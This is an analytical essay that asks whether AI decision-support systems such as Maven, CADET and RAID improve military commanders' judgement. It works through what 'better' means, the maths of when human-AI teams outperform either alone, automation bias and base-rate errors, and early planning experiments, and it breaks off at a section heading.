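# AI decision support for military commanders: whether it improves their judgement, and the ethics of the advantage

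## What decision-support systems do for commanders and what better evaluation means

A military decision-support system is software that gathers information, interprets it or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to a human. Commanders and their staffs use such systems to see where friendly and enemy units are, estimate what an opponent will do next, compare plans and match weapons with targets. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has switched them on.

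Officials and suppliers in several countries claim that artificial intelligence (AI) now lets commanders evaluate situations better and give better orders. The claim is hard to test as stated, because "better" can mean several things and a system can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees, which are chains of if-then questions. Such rule-based software always gives the same answer to the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. With machine learning, developers instead feed a program large numbers of examples, and it adjusts itself until its outputs fit them. The resulting models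 can cope with video, speech and free text, which hand-written rules handle badly, but even their developers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. In current debate, the term "decision-support system" on its own usually means this newer kind.

The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in drone footage. Google was the original technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to Tom's Hardware in *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The software company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of battlefield data in one interface. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In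 October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

### From a sensor report to an order

Suppose a brigade holds a bridge, and a drone films a vehicle on a road to it. Software can do four kinds of work between the video and the commander's order.

A decision-support system can detect possible targets. A computer-vision model draws a box around a vehicle and labels it "military truck", perhaps with a confidence of 80 per cent. According to Tom's Hardware, Maven's display outlines potential targets in yellow and marks friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. If the truck in the yellow box belongs to a farmer, the label is a false positive, meaning that the system has wrongly marked a person or object as a military target. The confidence figure is useful only if the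 system is well calibrated, which means that about 80 of every 100 vehicles it labels at 80 per cent are military. Users' trust is also called calibrated when it matches how often the system is right.

Software can also combine data from different sources. A fusion program links the box on the video to a radar track, an intercepted call and a satellite image of a depot, and the commander sees a truck from an ammunition column. Palantir's public demonstrations show Maven drawing on more than 150 sources. Another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, notifies users when the data meet conditions they have set, and takes questions in plain English; Wood and colleagues report both features as the company's own claims. Combining data can make a mistake look more solid. If the intercepted call came from a different vehicle, the fused picture is wrong even though it contains more detail than the raw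 video.

The next task is prediction. A program can use the truck's speed and the state of the road to estimate when it will reach the bridge. It has much less evidence for answering questions about human intentions, such as whether the driver means to stop there or whether the column is a sign of a coming attack.

Finally, software can recommend courses of action, which are candidate plans for reaching the commander's aim, such as continuing to watch, blocking the road, striking the truck, or letting it pass and following it. For a strike, a Maven function called the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes which weapons platform and munition to use.

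People make decisions throughout this chain. Nadibaidze and colleagues list the stages of targeting as designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving, and people can intervene at any of them. An analyst can reject the label, a legal adviser can object, and the commander can refuse to approve. Earlier and elsewhere, other people set the confidence at which a box appears on the screen or decided which data feeds to connect. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

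A signature doesn't show how much of the judgement belongs to the person who signs. A commander who sees one yellow box and one proposed weapon, and approves both within seconds, may be acting on a judgement they never reached themselves. Philosophers call this deference. It can be careless, but it can also be reasonable, as when people defer to their doctor. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role, when in some cases the software appears to shrink that role.

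### Three levels of situational evaluation

Situational evaluation is a commander's judgement of what is there, what it means and what will happen next. These three parts follow the work of Mica Endsley, an engineer who from the late 1980s developed the standard account of what she called situation awareness.

Her lowest level is perceiving the elements of the situation, such as a truck, its position and its heading. The middle level is understanding what those elements mean together. Three trucks from the same depot in one night may mean that an artillery unit is stocking up. The highest level is projecting what comes next, for instance that the guns will be ready by dawn. Each level draws on the one below, but a staff can succeed at one and fail at the next, for example by mapping every truck without foreseeing the bombardment.

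*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells the story of Croesus, which shows the gap between having correct information and understanding it. Croesus asked the oracles whether he should march against the Persians, and they answered that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He marched and destroyed his own empire.

Endsley's levels describe a state of the commander's mind, so software that shows more accurate information improves the commander's evaluation only if the commander takes it in. Attention is limited, and greater awareness of some things can reduce awareness of others. An officer who follows the trucks highlighted on a screen may stop looking at a footpath that no model highlights.

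Military writers often describe this work using the American colonel John Boyd's OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Wood and colleagues argue that decision support contributes mainly to observing and orienting, where it sorts raw intelligence and builds a picture from scattered data. It can then generate and rank courses of action for deciding.

### Five meanings of "better"

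Someone who says that AI improves command may mean that the commander decides faster, measured as the time between receiving the report and issuing the order. Speed is valuable when the truck will be out of reach in ten minutes, but if the label is wrong, a faster process only produces the mistake sooner. A staff can use the minutes it saves to check the label or to carry out more strikes.

Another claim is that decision-support systems give commanders more options. Courses of action are easy to count, but ten plans may be ten versions of one idea, and each takes time to read.

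A third meaning of "better" is that experts rate the plan higher. Experienced officers score it for feasibility, completeness or fit with the commander's aim, ideally without knowing who or what wrote it. These scores come closer to measuring the plan's quality, but the officers are judging a document that no enemy has yet reacted to, and they may prefer plans that look like the ones they learned to write.

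"Better" may also mean that the commander has a more accurate picture of the situation, which is the meaning closest to situational evaluation. Testing this means comparing what the commander believed about the truck, the column and the coming attack with what turned out to be true, and checking whether their confidence matched how often they were right. The test needs a reliable record of the facts, which is often unavailable in war but can be kept during exercises.

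The last kind of improvement is a better outcome, both for the mission and in lives saved or lost. Most people ultimately care about this kind, but it is the hardest to establish, because a sound decision can end badly by chance and nobody can fight the same battle again without the software. Success in the mission can also conflict with saving lives, as when an attack takes a bridge but kills the people who live beside it.

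None of the five guarantees another. A commander can decide faster with a less accurate picture of the situation, or have a more accurate picture and still choose a poor plan. The military term "decision advantage" makes them easier to confuse because it means deciding faster *or* better than an opponent, so evidence of speed alone satisfies it. The advantage is also relative, so if both armies halve the time they take to decide, neither gains on the other.

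### Three comparisons

Even with one meaning of "better" fixed, the result depends on which performances are compared. In an invented example, an officer working alone correctly identifies 80 of 100 vehicles, and a classifier working alone correctly identifies 90. When the officer works with the classifier's labels on the screen, she corrects 3 of its 10 mistakes but overrules it in 8 cases where it was right. Together they score 85 (90 plus 3 minus 8), which is better than the officer alone but worse than the classifier alone.

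Suppose an officer scores 80 alone and 85 with the software, and the software scores 90 alone. The software outperforms the officer by 10 points, the officer does 5 points better with the software than without it, and the two together do 5 points worse than the software alone. An advocate can accurately cite the second comparison, and a sceptic the third.

The comparisons also answer different practical questions. Testing the machine against humans shows how well the software does a task that somebody has defined for it. An army deciding whether to give the software to its staffs needs to compare humans using the machine with humans working alone. Comparing humans using the machine with the machine alone shows whether human review adds accuracy, which is only one of the reasons for having a person there. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advises commanders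 to ask about the capabilities and limits of human and machine as a single system in a given context. Testing the machine against humans cannot show how that combined system performs, even if the machine does well.

The officer scores lower than the classifier because of how she handles its advice. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the user could have known. This may explain some of the 7 mistakes she let through, though a few may have been impossible for anyone to spot. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, as she did 8 times. The two faults need opposite remedies. Telling her to be more sceptical may help her catch another mistake or two, but it may also lead her to reject several more correct labels.

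### Three duties in the law of war

An evaluation before an attack must also meet legal requirements, which the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions codifies. Distinction requires commanders to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm a commander should expect is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precautions are the feasible steps a commander must take to limit mistakes and civilian harm: verifying that the truck is military, choosing a weapon and a moment that spare the people nearby, and calling off the strike if the truck turns out to be a farmer's. Distinction depends mainly on perceiving and understanding the situation, while proportionality depends mainly on projecting what will happen. Software can help with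 parts of this, for example by estimating how far a blast will reach. Deciding how much expected harm is excessive is a different kind of task, because people have no agreed unit for weighing deaths against a bridge. The legal test also depends on what the commander could reasonably have known and expected at the time, so a good or bad outcome does not by itself show whether the judgement was sound.

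### The claim and the doubters' first reply

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a formal programme of record by the end of September, which would give it a dedicated line in the defence budget. In his memo, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), he promises a capability that "reliably delivers decision advantage across all domains". CJADC2 is the plan to connect all American sensors, weapons and decision-makers. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI office, says in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* that "we need to make better decisions faster with data". The U.S. Army, in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, says Maven improves situational awareness and speeds up decisions.

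Other governments have made similar claims, some of them bolder. Probasco and colleagues collected statements ranging from a Japanese target of faster decisions by 2027 to a Russian prediction that AI will eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation. According to a more reserved Australian study in the same collection, high-level strategic decisions are beyond the current state of AI. Among suppliers promising insight, the French company Thales offers Anticipe, which combines wargaming with machine learning and is meant to give commanders insights they can use when they need them.

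Many of these statements mix different meanings of "better". The Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) article *Alexa, Write my OPORD* (operation order) credits machine learning, in two sentences, with accuracy, flexibility, speed, awareness and more successful outcomes. The figures officials cite are narrower than these claims, measuring only pace and volume. Stanley said the work shown in a Maven demonstration once took hours, and he told the conference Harper covered that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. These figures don't show how many of the targets the system identified correctly, or whether commanders understood the war any better.

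Doubters start with validation, which means checking a model against what really happens. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. They draw a comparison with weather forecasting, where scientists have long observation records, dense instruments and well-understood laws, yet can forecast reliably only about a week ahead. An enemy commander is harder to forecast than a storm, and more data will not remove all the uncertainty. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin ten thousand times can be very sure that heads comes up about half the time, but is no better at predicting the next toss.

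CSET adds that combat data are scarce and that opponents try to deceive the sensors. In a separate analysis of escalation, CSET describes a dilemma in which leaders adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield but then face a new uncertainty about when the AI will fail. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems already shape lethal decisions but attract little policy scrutiny because policymakers presume that a human is still deciding.

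The objection about validation is strongest against predictions of what people will do. Detection is easier to test, since an army can run a model on images in which it already knows where the trucks are. But a model that does well on those images may not do well on others. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It would not necessarily work on images of Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another, and they would prefer that people name the system they mean instead of arguing about "AI".

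## When advice should improve a judgement, in theory

Suppose an officer judges whether each vehicle on a road is military, then sees what the software concluded and either keeps her answer or changes it. With only two possible answers, advice can change the result in two ways. If she was wrong and the adviser right, switching gains a correct judgement. If she was right and the adviser wrong, switching loses one. When they agree, she has no reason to change anything. Writing P for probability, this gives:

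gain = P(officer wrong, adviser right) × rate of switching to right advice − P(officer right, adviser wrong) × rate of switching to wrong advice

Her accuracy with advice is her accuracy alone plus this gain. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum in different notation.

In an invented case, the officer judges 2,000 vehicles and is right about 70 per cent of them, while the adviser is right about 85 per cent. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is as accurate on the vehicles she gets wrong as on those she gets right. The adviser is therefore right about 510 of the 600 vehicles she gets wrong, and wrong about 210 of the 1,400 she gets right.

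If she switches to right advice 60 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 30 per cent of the time, she gains 306 correct judgements and loses 63. She ends with 1,643 right, or 82 per cent, which is 12 points better than she did alone but still short of the adviser's 1,700. A more discerning officer, who switches to right advice 90 per cent of the time and to wrong advice only 20 per cent of the time, gains 459 and loses 42. She ends with 1,817 right, or 91 per cent, which is better than either she or the adviser did alone.

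### Telling good advice from bad

An officer who cannot tell good advice from bad switches to the adviser's answer at the same rate whether it is right or wrong. If that rate is 50 per cent, she scores 77.5 per cent, and if it is 100 per cent, she scores the same as the adviser. To do better than the adviser, she must sometimes overrule it and be right more than half the time when she does. The first officer overrules the adviser 351 times and is right in 42 per cent of those cases, while the second overrules it 219 times and is right in 77 per cent.

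*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this. Provided the person changes her answer only when she disagrees with the machine, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if she is usually right when she overrules the machine and the machine is usually right when she gives way to it. If the machine is more accurate than the person, it is enough that she is usually right when she overrules it.

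They then examined seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and decided again. In three of the studies, the doctors and AI together did better than either alone. Radiologists reading knee scans overruled a simulated AI 440 times and were right in 46 per cent of those cases, so their final decisions scored 77 per cent, below the AI's 80 per cent. Endoscopists judging video clips of colorectal lesions overruled a real system 1,205 times and were right in 79 per cent of those cases. Their final decisions scored 80 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the doctors alone and 73 per cent for the system alone.

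Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts fit that explanation poorly, because in all four studies doctors kept a wrong answer despite correct advice at least five times as often as they gave up a correct answer after wrong advice. If anything, they overruled the AI too readily. A simpler explanation is that a stronger adviser is right in more of the disagreements, so people have to be more selective about when they overrule it.

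The wider evidence shows the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually beat either alone when the people were stronger than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

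One set of experiments in that collection shows both results. At classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the pair 90. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI again 73 and the pair 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. These systems are now old, but a better AI does not remove the difficulty, because it also raises the score the pair has to beat.

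Adding detail to advice may not help people tell whether it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as distinguishing correct from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. As the display became richer, the share of trials in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, still below the 75 per cent they would have reached by always following the AI. They became more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes.

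Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't depend on this skill. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. With the invented figures and a second officer who is also right 70 per cent of the time, this yields 1,694 correct judgements, or 85 per cent. That is more accurate than the first officer with advice but no more accurate than the adviser alone, and it takes a second officer's time in 36 per cent of cases. The procedure was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten civilian datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Ordinary advice did worse partly because people adopted only 34 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them.

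### When officer and adviser make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a generous assumption. The officer and the software may be looking at the same blurred video, or the software may have learned from labels written by people with her training. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure the overlap with an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and rises as the two make more of the same mistakes:

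P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, 0.30 and 0.15 in the invented case. If ρ is about 0.49, the officer and the adviser are both wrong on 250 vehicles instead of 90, even though their individual error rates are unchanged.

| Out of 2,000 vehicles | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,190 | 1,350 |
| Officer wrong, adviser right | 510 | 350 |
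| Officer right, adviser wrong | 210 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 250 |
| Right after advice, switching rates 60% and 30% | 1,643 (82%) | 1,595 (80%) |
| Right after advice, switching rates 90% and 20% | 1,817 (91%) | 1,705 (85%) |

The discerning officer now beats the adviser by 5 vehicles instead of 117. At a ρ of 0.64, the highest these two accuracies allow, she also makes every mistake the adviser makes, so she cannot correct any of them, however discerning she is.

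Shared mistakes are also hard to notice, because agreement looks like confirmation. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI advisers. When teams started with the right answer, wrong advice misled them 1.7 per cent of the time overall, but more than 10 per cent when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

A related mistake is to count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose an officer thinks an attack is as likely as not, and then reads an intercepted message that is four times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if one is not. She should now put the chance of attack at 80 per cent. The software also calculates 80 per cent from the same message. If she treats its report as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94 per cent sure without learning anything new.

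In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show that accurate advice can make decisions worse. In their model, advice helps when the adviser's information overlaps little with the person's. When the overlap is moderate, a strong adviser helps but a weak one makes decisions worse. When it is large, the best arrangement is always for either the person or the machine to decide alone. An intelligence staff that reads the same feeds as its fusion program could easily have moderate or large overlap with it.

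An adviser that makes different mistakes from its users also has to earn their trust. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) argues that people trust an adviser that agrees with them but gain most from one that helps where their own judgement is weak, and that no single model can be best at both.

### Looking for rare targets

Most objects in a survey of a war zone are not military, so a detector that rarely mislabels an object can still be wrong about most of the objects it flags. In another invented example, a survey covers 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. The detector flags 90 per cent of the military objects and 2 per cent of the rest. That produces 90 correct flags and 198 false positives, so only 31 per cent of the 288 flags are correct.

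The same detector classifies 97.9 per cent of all objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent. Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed truck and a wrongly flagged farmer, although a commander has good reason to weigh these mistakes differently.

An officer who knows that the detector finds 90 per cent of targets may assume that a flagged object is 90 per cent likely to be a target. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because it ignores how rare targets are. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard medical example, which even physicians often get wrong. If 1 per cent of the women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80 per cent of cancers and clears 90 per cent of healthy women, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have the disease.

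In their experiment, 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue. When the advice came from a tool trained on too many dengue cases, participants found it harder to judge when to rely on it, and the tool's bias and the participants' neglect of base rates reinforced each other. A detector trained mostly on pictures of tanks might affect its users similarly, though the experiment did not test that.

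Because two in three flags are wrong, someone has to check them. Checking all 288 takes 24 staff hours at five minutes each, or 2.4 hours at 30 seconds each. Suppose the longer check catches 90 per cent of the false positives, the shorter check catches half, and neither rejects a real target. About 20 civilian objects then get through the longer check, and 99 get through the shorter one. The shorter check saves 21.6 staff hours, but it puts 79 more civilian objects on the target list and reduces the military share of the list from 82 per cent to 48 per cent.

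The short check would do no harm if it caught as many errors as the long one, so anyone claiming that time was saved needs to measure how many errors the reviewers still catch. A staff may also use the saved time to check more flags, and a campaign that strikes hundreds of targets a day encourages this. The staff could give 2,880 flags the short check in 24 hours, and if those flags contained the same share of errors, the check would miss 990 civilian objects.

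### Why war makes the figures worse

These calculations all assume that a detector's error rates stay constant. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Arthur Holland Michel sorts the reasons for doubting a system's output into uncertainties, assumptions and biases. He argues that users have to weigh all three against the particular decision they face, and that machine learning makes this harder.

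Other models, like the one trained on floods in Houston, can fail when conditions change. Probasco and colleagues note that models which had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also warn against using software tuned to one dialect of Arabic to gauge public feeling across the Middle East. If unfamiliar conditions lowered the invented detector's hit rate from 90 to 80 per cent and doubled its false-positive rate to 4 per cent, only one in six of its 476 flags would be right, though the screen might look exactly as it did before.

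An enemy also tries to cause errors. If the enemy adds 100 decoys and the detector flags 90 of them, the share of correct flags falls from 31 to 24 per cent. A good decoy fools both the officer and the software, so they make the same error, and a second opinion helps least with shared errors. The ICRC, in observations published with the report, says that an adversary can manipulate a model's inputs to cause errors that operators cannot detect, and that changes in the adversary's behaviour can quickly make training data obsolete.

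Some of the information is missing altogether. Sensors may cover the roads well and the footpaths hardly at all, so an empty patch on the map can mean that nobody is there or that nobody has looked. Without reliable records in war, officers also lack the feedback they need to learn when the software goes wrong.

Advice can also lead people to gather less information. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment helps a lot if the patient is severely ill, helps a little if the patient is at low risk, and does harm if the patient has a third condition. Without AI, the doctor orders tests. An AI that identifies severe illness perfectly makes further tests seem not worth their cost, so the doctor never separates the low-risk patients from those whom treatment would harm. The value of the treatment decisions falls by about 17.6 per cent. In this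 example the savings on tests outweigh that loss, but in another they do not. An officer who stops asking for another drone pass once the software has given its answer could likewise save on reconnaissance but make worse decisions without realising it.

Small chances of error also add up when software combines sources. Suppose a recommendation depends on four steps: the label on the truck, its link to an intercepted call, the identification of its unit and the forecast of where it is going. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only 66 per cent of the time. The commander may see the recommendation without any of these figures.

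Holland Michel observes that when software merges steps at which people used to intervene, the user may be left to judge only whether to rely on the system. That judgement becomes more complex with each step the software takes over. An early mistake can also carry through all the later steps. Some steps may rest on assumptions the user never sees, for example that a person with a gun is a fighter, when he may be a police officer.

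### The case for a gain

These difficulties mostly affect whether a commander using software can outperform the software alone. It is easier for her to do better with the software than without it. If the software is more accurate than she is, she improves by following its advice in any fixed share of cases, even if she cannot tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues found that in civilian tasks strong, middling and weak performers all did better with AI advice than alone.

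The argument for advice is strongest when staff do not have time to examine everything. Examining all 10,000 objects for five minutes each would take 833 staff hours. In 24 staff hours, they could examine 288 objects, which would include about three military ones on average if chosen at random. If they checked the detector's 288 flags instead, they could find 90. The detector is therefore very useful for deciding where to look, even though about two-thirds of its flags are wrong, as long as staff check them.

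Software can also keep every recorded sighting of a truck and compare thousands of reports that no officer has time to read. Commanders have a legal reason to want this breadth, because the law of war requires them to assess the information available from all sources. The ICRC accepts that decision-support systems may help them do this if armies design and use the systems appropriately, but it doubts that relying on a single output would meet the requirement.

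Holland Michel also reports the argument that software can compensate for human fatigue, stress and lapses of concentration. Suppose that a sleepless night reduces the officer's accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent, while the adviser's stays at 85. With switching rates of 60 and 30 per cent, she scores 78 per cent with advice, more than the 70 she scores alone when rested. Exhaustion may also make her worse at judging the advice, but even if she follows it at random half the time, she scores 72.5. The adviser's mistakes do not depend on how long she has been awake, so independent errors are more plausible here than usual.

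All of this concerns choices between fixed answers. A staff has to write a course of action, so the balance may be different there. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when choosing among set options, but slightly better when creating something open-ended. The gain on open-ended tasks was based on only 34 measurements and was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

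## Planning experiments that compared staffs with machines

There is no known correct answer to check a battle plan against, so researchers who want to test whether software helps a staff write better plans can ask experienced officers to grade them or have a commander fight a live opponent in a simulation. American researchers tried both methods in the early 2000s. Their software was far simpler than today's, but in some ways their experiments were stricter than those the US Air Force ran in 2025.

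### CADET and the disguised plans

The US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool), a program that turns a commander's sketch and short statement into a detailed plan. The statement might say that one task force will attack along a certain road while another holds a river. CADET uses rules drawn from experts' knowledge to break each task into smaller ones, assign units, choose routes, and estimate losses and supplies. It also identifies likely enemy reactions and adds counteractions. If one unit has to pass through another's lines, for instance, CADET assumes that enemy artillery will shell it and adds tasks to find and hit the guns. It doesn't plan beyond these counteractions because the developers found that further steps were too uncertain to be useful.

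All this took about 20 seconds on a laptop. The plan, with up to 500 actions, appeared as a synchronisation matrix, a table with time across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and logistics down the side. Three or four staff officers typically need two to eight hours to do the same work by hand.

*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes two tests of CADET. One compared five brigade attack plans that human staffs had written during Army exercises with plans that CADET produced from the same sketches. A retired officer edited CADET's plans, changing no more than 3 per cent of the entries. Nine judges, mostly serving officers between major and colonel, graded both sets of plans out of ten for correctness and completeness, with 5 representing typical Army work.

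The judges did not know how each plan was produced, and none of them saw two plans for the same scenario. To guard against prejudice about appearance, the researchers also made a second copy of every plan. The copies of human plans had uniform terms and correct spelling, so that they looked like a computer's work, while the copies of CADET plans had spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations.

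CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. By scenario, according to *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016), CADET won two, lost two and drew one. Kott and colleagues also give the averages for the undisguised plans, and rough figures for the disguised ones follow from the overall means:

| Who wrote the plan | Looked hand-made | Looked computer-made |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3.9 | about 4.9 |
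| CADET with an editor | about 4.0 | 4.4 |

Tidying the human plans seems to have raised their grade by about a point, five times the gap between the human plans and CADET's. Each figure comes from only about nine gradings, and the grades varied widely, so the increase may be due to chance. But if the researchers had used only the undisguised plans, they would have reported CADET ahead by half a point.

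Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saves time "without loss of quality", but their sample is too small to rule out a loss. With 36 gradings in all and a standard deviation of about 2, the true difference in quality could easily be a point in either direction.

The evidence that CADET saved time is more convincing. A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, including editing, compared with 16 for a human staff. Nobody had recorded how long these staffs worked, so the 16 hours is an estimate by people who had watched similar exercises. The researchers also left out the time needed to enter the sketch into the program, because they expected staffs to receive sketches in digital form soon. Even if data entry had taken an hour, a CADET plan would have required less than a tenth of the labour.

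The judges graded how well each plan filled in an outline that a human commander had already chosen. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether software can help a commander choose the right outline.

In the other test, an Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth gave the same planning tasks to two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels, who had 11 to 23 years of service. One team used CADET and related tools, and the other worked by hand. Kott and colleagues report that the CADET team finished much faster with plans of "comparable" quality, but they give no figures for speed or quality. With only one team on each side, differences between the officers could have created or hidden a difference in quality.

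The laboratory wanted to know whether such tools would make officers plan by the book and become predictable to an enemy, and found no sign of this. Kott and colleagues suggest that officers who can test ideas quickly might even try more unusual ones, though they don't present this as a result.

They also noticed that users had trouble reading CADET's matrices, even though every staff officer knows the format. They attributed this to a matrix being good shorthand for one's own thinking but poor at conveying someone else's. A staff that spends four hours filling in the matrix learns why each task is there, while officers who receive the finished matrix after 20 seconds still have to work that out. The comparison should include the time this takes.

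### RAID and the simulated city

From 2004 to 2008 DARPA ran a programme called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which tested software against human opponents. In a typical battle, an officer commanded 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles in a simulated city, against 20 small teams of insurgents. Experienced wargamers played the insurgents and could use any tactics they liked. In half of the battles the commander had four human advisers. In the other half he had no staff, and RAID predicted the enemy's moves and recommended moves to him.

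*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports on the first two experiments. The same commander fought each battle twice, once with the staff and once with RAID, several days apart. The order varied so that practice would not always favour one over the other. Nobody told the opposing wargamers which kind of help the commander had, and they said afterwards that they could not tell.

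The researchers scored each battle with a weighted formula. In outline, it has this form:

score = w₁ × progress towards the objective + w₂ × enemy killed − w₃ × friendly losses − w₄ × civilian casualties

Operational experts reviewed the weights, w₁ to w₄, which varied with the type of mission. The weights can decide which side wins the comparison. Suppose one way of fighting kills ten more insurgents and two more civilians than another, and the two are otherwise equal. It scores higher only if a civilian death counts less than five times as much as an insurgent death. A single "effectiveness" score therefore includes a moral judgement as well as a measurement.

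Commanders scored higher with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs. If RAID made no difference, a result at least that favourable would still occur about a quarter of the time. In the second experiment, of nine pairs, scores averaged 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the human staff, and had a standard deviation of 10 points. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81 per cent, well short of the usual standard of 95.

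RAID was much better than the staff at the separate task of predicting where the enemy would go, with half the average error in distance. It also identified demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner, although the wargamers were acting out emotions the researchers had assigned them. RAID detected four of nine feints and the staff detected three. RAID's much more accurate forecasts of enemy movements came with only a small and uncertain improvement in results.

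Two features of the design limit what the scores show about command. Both sides could see the position, strength and movement of every unit, so commanders did not have to cope with the missing information that makes a real city dangerous. Commanders using RAID also had to follow its general recommendations, departing from them only as far as needed to carry them out. Ownby and Kott imposed this rule so that the score would reflect the software's advice, but it gave commanders little chance to reject good advice or catch bad advice.

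RAID could be useful without beating the staff. DARPA's goal was for a small staff with the software to score as high as a large one without it. On average, one commander using RAID did at least as well as one with four advisers. The comparison set a high standard, because officers at this level do not normally have a dedicated staff during a battle.

Later RAID experiments removed the perfect information. The commander began with reports on only about a fifth to a quarter of the enemy, and the insurgents could hide. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, explain how they judged the software under these conditions. They did not simply measure how far its picture was from the truth, because the result would depend heavily on the quality of the reports and the cunning of the enemy. They compared its error with that of a human staff that received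 the same information, and counted the software as valid if

P(software's error < staff's error) > θ

where P is again probability and θ is the lowest probability the users will accept. This makes for a fair contest, but it sets no limit on how wrong the software may be. If an enemy fools everyone, the software can pass by being slightly less wrong than the staff.

To measure error, Kott and Milks drew equal circles around all the estimated enemy positions and enlarged them until they covered half of the real positions. The error was 76 metres or less for 60 per cent of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less for the same share of the staff's. About 34 per cent of RAID's estimates came within 50 metres, compared with 10 per cent of the staff's. The measure leaves out the half of the enemy farthest from the estimates, which might include the team waiting in ambush. Kott and Milks acknowledge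 that covering 60 per cent of the positions instead of half could lead to quite different conclusions.

*Kinetic and Cyber* (2015) describes this as comparing the situation awareness of the staff with that of the tool. In Endsley's sense, awareness belongs to the person who decides, but the researchers compared the estimates on the screen, not what the commander believed after looking at them. Still, RAID provides better evidence than most later experiments that a tool can give a more accurate picture, because the simulation recorded every insurgent's actual location.

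### DASH 1 and the seven-fold speed-up

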